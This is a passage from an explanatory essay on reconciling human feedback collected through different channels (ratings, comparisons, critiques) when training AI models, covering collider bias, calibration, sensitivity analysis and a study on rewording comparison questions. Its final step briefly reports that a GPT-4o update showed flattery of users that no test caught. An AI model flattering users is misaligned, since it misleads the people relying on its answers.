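| Short answers with a critique | 100 | 0% |

An analyst who looks at each channel separately will find that, among answers with a critique, long ones are far more accurate than short ones, because a short answer gets a critique only if it is inaccurate. Statisticians call this collider bias, because length and accuracy both influence the variable that the analyst holds fixed. The developer could have avoided it by assigning answers to channels at random. Tomova and colleagues think that some selection is the norm in surveys, and it is probably just as common in annotation.

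A second remedy discards the answers given in other modes and imputes what those people would have said in the reference mode, using the answers of people who did respond in it. Tomova and colleagues call the discarding "arguably wasteful". Much like adjustment, the method also assumes that the analyst has measured whatever led people into one mode or the other. If annotators compared only easy pairs, their comparisons are a poor basis for predicting how they would have compared hard ones.

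Calibration uses a subsample of people who answered in both modes. The analyst estimates how their answers differ between modes and uses that difference to adjust everyone else's answers. According to Tomova and colleagues, this requires no assumption about why people ended up in each mode, but such subsamples are rare in surveys. Developers can create them more easily because they pay annotators by the task.

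A calibrated correction may not suit the rest of the data. A length bonus measured on medical questions may not apply to poetry, and one measured on novices may be too large for experts. The correction also has its own error. Suppose the nurses' bonus estimated from the bridge sample is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.3. A would then lead by 0.2 in the corrected ratings, but with a standard error of at least 0.3. More ratings outside the bridge sample wouldn't bring this below 0.3, because they would all share the same correction. A developer with a small bridge sample might do better to leave the ratings out.

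When there is no good estimate of the mode effect, an analyst can vary the assumed value and see when the conclusion changes. In the nurse's example, with equal weights and comparisons as the reference, B stays ahead only if the ratings' length bonus is below 0.1. If every plausible figure lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the developer can pick A without knowing the exact bonus. Tomova and colleagues recommend calibration or this kind of sensitivity analysis when both mode effects and selection are likely to be large.

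Jeon and colleagues suggest that when people can choose how to give feedback, the choice itself is a source of information. A person who switches a robot off has decided that a correction or an instruction wouldn't be enough. A user who writes three sentences of criticism when a thumbs down was available may care more about the fault, or may just enjoy writing. The developer would therefore need to know how people choose between channels before drawing conclusions from their choices.

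### Changing the question instead

Tomova and colleagues note that most advice on mode effects is about preventing them through survey design. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, apply a similar idea to comparisons by leaving the observation model unchanged and trying to make people's answers fit it.

Their participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains points for collecting coins and reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short clips. One observation model assumes that people prefer the clip with more points in it. Another assumes that people prefer the clip with better decisions, even if the points would come later. A vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from its destination may earn more points within the clip but make worse decisions.

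The researchers tried three ways to move people towards one model or the other: displaying the relevant totals, training people to calculate them, and rewording the question. The rewording replaced the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". They compared each group with a control group and trained reward models on the answers.

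| Change | Intended basis for choosing | Did choices move towards it? | Did the reward model improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the totals | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the totals | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | Yes | No |
| Training | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Decisions | No | Yes |
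| Rewording the question | Points | Slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Decisions | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the totals is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them wouldn't need to ask anyone. Training is more practical but tiring. People who had learned to calculate the quality of decisions and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating, which may be why their choices didn't change.

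The groups were also small, at about 40 people in each condition with displayed totals and nine or ten in each of the others. The significance tests treated each judgment as a separate observation, which overstates the certainty of results from ten people. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to produce one shift produced a different, statistically significant one. Developers therefore need to test a new wording before relying on it.

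One objection is that this method shapes the preferences it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they change only how people express their preferences, not their underlying values. That is a fair reply for their game, because the researchers had taught everyone the same scoring system, but a nurse judging warmth has no such system. If annotators sometimes form a preference while answering, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, asking them which answer shows better judgment may help create the preference it records.

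The objection also applies to leaving the question unchanged, since "Which do you prefer?" encourages people to focus on some things and not others. A developer can at least choose a question that matches how the model will use people's answers. But if she trains annotators to choose the response they would rate higher, she can't then present the match between ratings and choices as evidence that both are right.

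Making the channels agree can also discard information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting answers to different questions. For example, winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, even if buying the ticket was a bad decision, and a question about only one of these would miss the other. If ratings capture how a reply feels to a patient who sees nothing else, and comparisons capture what the reply leaves out, a developer may want to keep both and decide openly how to weigh them.

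### A procedure for a mixed pipeline

No published study appears to have carried out all of the following steps with human judgments of AI outputs. The order matters because later steps can't repair mistakes in earlier ones.

1. **Choose the reference channel for each quality.** The developer should decide this from the purpose of the data before seeing which choice produces the more convenient model.

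2. **Remove avoidable differences.** The channels should share guidelines and definitions, and as far as possible the same layout. Experiments with human labellers have shown that layout alone changes labels. The evidence on rewording questions comes from small groups playing a game.

3. **Assign people and items to channels at random, and record who judged what.** Survey researchers have long used random assignment for this purpose. Where hard items must go to experts, some of those items should also go through the other channels.

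4. **Collect a bridge sample with repeats in the same channel.** Researchers have had the same people rate and compare both chatbot answers and paintings. Including same-channel repeats for both ratings and comparisons, or adding demonstrations and language, remains largely untested.

5. **Estimate thresholds and reliability, then the differences in bias.** Tests of separate reliabilities consist mostly of simulations, plus the seven people in the study by Ghosal and colleagues. Bias terms for channels, as opposed to individual annotators, still need a trial on real annotation data.

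6. **Correct the other channels, and vary the correction.** Calibration and sensitivity analysis are established methods for surveys. Their effect on a trained language model is unknown. If the preferred answer changes within the plausible range of corrections, the developer should collect a larger bridge sample or use the reference channel alone.

7. **Train with and without the correction, and judge the results in more than one channel.** Bansal and colleagues have tried this kind of cross-check, and found that the better training method depended on how people judged the outputs. The developer also needs direct tests for known faults such as flattery. OpenAI had no such test in place for its GPT-4o update, and has since said that it will block a launch over problems of this kind even when users' feedback looks good.
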